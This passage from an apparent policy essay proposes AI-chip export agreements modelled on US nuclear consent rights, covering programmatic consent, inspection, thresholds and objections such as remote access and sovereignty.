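The rental resembles reprocessing more than an ordinary transfer, so it would go on the stricter track and face the "significant increase" test. Read literally, this test would be much too easy to pass. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips equivalent to roughly a million H100s have already reached China, so another 1,000 would add only 0.1 percent. A hundred similar requests could each pass for the same reason, even though together they would provide 100,000 chips. A sensible test for chips would therefore count everything officials had approved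 for Chinese-owned customers that year.

The review could also cost the company the business. If the chips stood idle for 105 days at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, it would lose about $5 million in rent:

1,000 chips × 24 hours × 105 days × $2 ≈ $5 million

In practice it would probably rent them to somebody else, and the firm in Singapore would look for another supplier. So case-by-case consent would discourage many rentals without any formal refusal, including some that officials would have approved.

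#### Under programmatic consent

With programmatic consent, the two governments would settle most of this in advance. One annex would list the campus's owner, address and number of chips, and another would list approved destinations, each with its own chip agreement. Every month, the company would report the serial numbers of the chips on site and the share of computing time used by each customer, identified by its ultimate parent company. Malaysian officials would audit these reports, and American inspectors could join them at short notice.

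If Vietnam was on the list, the company could sell the 2,000 chips immediately and report the sale afterwards. A yearly limit, such as 10 percent of the campus's chips, would stop the company from becoming a wholesaler, and this sale would just fit within that limit. If Vietnam was not on the list, the request would go through the ordinary review.

The United States would be unwise to give advance consent for the rental. It gave Japan and Euratom advance consent because it trusted the governments and companies that would handle the plutonium, but here it is unsure whether it can trust the customer's parent company in Shanghai. Euratom's agreement is stricter about exports of plutonium than of low-enriched uranium. A chip agreement could similarly approve ordinary resale in advance but require case-by-case consent for large rentals to Chinese-owned companies.

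Suspension should be easier to invoke than under the nuclear agreements. Unlike the Euratom agreement, a chip agreement could let the United States suspend a single campus after a missing shipment or a false customer report. Malaysia would then have to make the company cut off the customer within days. Cutting off an account is quicker than stopping a reprocessing plant, although it wouldn't recover any model the customer had already copied.

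### Objections

#### Too many requests

Cloud companies take on new customers every day, and a government office that had to approve each one would soon fall behind. Exempting customers below a threshold would reduce the workload. With a threshold of 760 chips per customer, a campus with 20,000 H200s could have at most 26 customers above the threshold at any one time. If data centers outside the United States and China held the equivalent of 5 million H100s, they could have at most about 6,600 such customers in total, and only the Chinese-owned ones would need approval. The NNSA office that handles nuclear retransfers already reviews about 6,000 export licence applications a year.

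However, the threshold has to rise as chips improve. If the same campus were filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips, more than 200 customers could be above the current threshold. Officials would then have to review much smaller businesses or raise the threshold, and raising it would let Chinese companies rent more computing power without asking permission.

#### Sovereignty and weak export laws

Governments may not want American officials to decide who can use a data center on their territory. Singapore's response to the November rule was polite but noncommittal. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to circumvent other countries' laws. Singaporean officials were also discussing the rule with the United States. Neither the statement nor the discussions oblige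 Singapore to enforce American licence conditions.

But the United States already imposes its rules on companies in Singapore and Malaysia without their governments' agreement. An agreement would at least give those governments something in return, most obviously an end to the licence requirement that the November rule created for chips going to the five listed countries. Malaysia would have good reason to negotiate, because the requirement favours American companies over Malaysian ones.

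Partners also worry about the privacy of their data. The Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends data centers inside the customer's country and confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip processes it. These measures would reassure the partner, but confidential computing would make inspection harder because it can also hide a prohibited training job from the operator. Just Security mentions "data embassies", in which data stored in a foreign data center would come under US jurisdiction. That might solve the inspectors' problem, but a government worried about its sovereignty seems unlikely to agree.

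Weak export laws are a separate problem, since a government can't keep its promises about resale if its customs officers lack the legal power to enforce them. The United States can address this by making stronger export laws a condition of programmatic consent. Malaysia's notice requirement for exports of American AI chips is a start. A partner that can't yet meet the condition could still buy chips, but it would need US approval for each resale.

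#### Rival suppliers

A buyer that finds the conditions too strict may turn to China. According to Just Security, the Trump administration is split over this, and officials close to the technology industry are more inclined to believe that China is ready to offer alternatives. The nuclear record offers some support for their view. *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2020), from the Center on Global Energy Policy, describes the United States as "increasingly on the outside looking in" on civil nuclear projects.

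For now, the United States is in a better position with chips than with reactors. Its companies design most of the best AI chips, and its allies make the chips and much of the machinery used to produce them. That position could disappear faster than American nuclear dominance did, since buyers replace chips every few years. The United States would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to support the conditions, as it needed France and Canada to stop South Korea's reprocessing plant.

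The best time to negotiate is therefore while buyers still strongly prefer American chips. A promise modelled on the Emirati nuclear agreement could cover all advanced chips in the buyer's country, whatever their origin, which would prevent operators from serving restricted customers on Chinese hardware. Few governments would accept this if they were free to buy from China, and the United States would probably have to offer a lot of chips in return.

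#### Remote use that leaves no physical trace

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access to powerful computing "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. A consent right modelled on shipments of spent fuel would not cover remote access, because the chips are never shipped to the user.

Remote use leaves other traces. The operator keeps billing records, and its systems record which accounts used which chips and for how long. A long training job on thousands of chips also produces a steady pattern of power use and network traffic. Inspectors with access to these records could find many undeclared customers, and an operator that wanted to hide one would have to falsify several kinds of record consistently.

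This is only a partial answer. Even accurate records may list only a shell company with no visible link to China, and inspectors would need help from banks and company registries in several countries to find the owner. O'Keefe describes early proposals for chips that could prove how people had used them or refuse to work outside an approved setting. Nobody yet knows how well such chips would resist a determined government. Until the chips work, consent to a rental will depend much more on the operator's honesty than consent to a resale does.

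#### A veto that nobody uses

Washington has rarely refused a formal nuclear request, and it has apparently never suspended a programmatic consent. Chip officials could easily become just as reluctant to refuse. American companies that want sales would press them to approve requests, as would partners whose investment or military support the United States wants. When the government takes a share of the revenue, as with H200 sales to China, it also has a financial reason to approve.

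A consent right can deter requests that would be refused, but outsiders can't measure this effect when the agency publishes only its approvals. The Commerce Department could publish yearly totals of requests, refusals and withdrawals, without naming the companies, so that Congress could see whether officials ever refused a request.

Short consent terms would help more. Japan's consent continues unless a US president finds grounds to suspend it, which would mean a public quarrel with an ally. Consent for a chip campus could instead expire after two years, and to renew it, the company and its government would have to show that their reports were accurate and their chips were still there. A US official with doubts could let the consent lapse or renew it for fewer chips, without having to accuse the partner of a breach.
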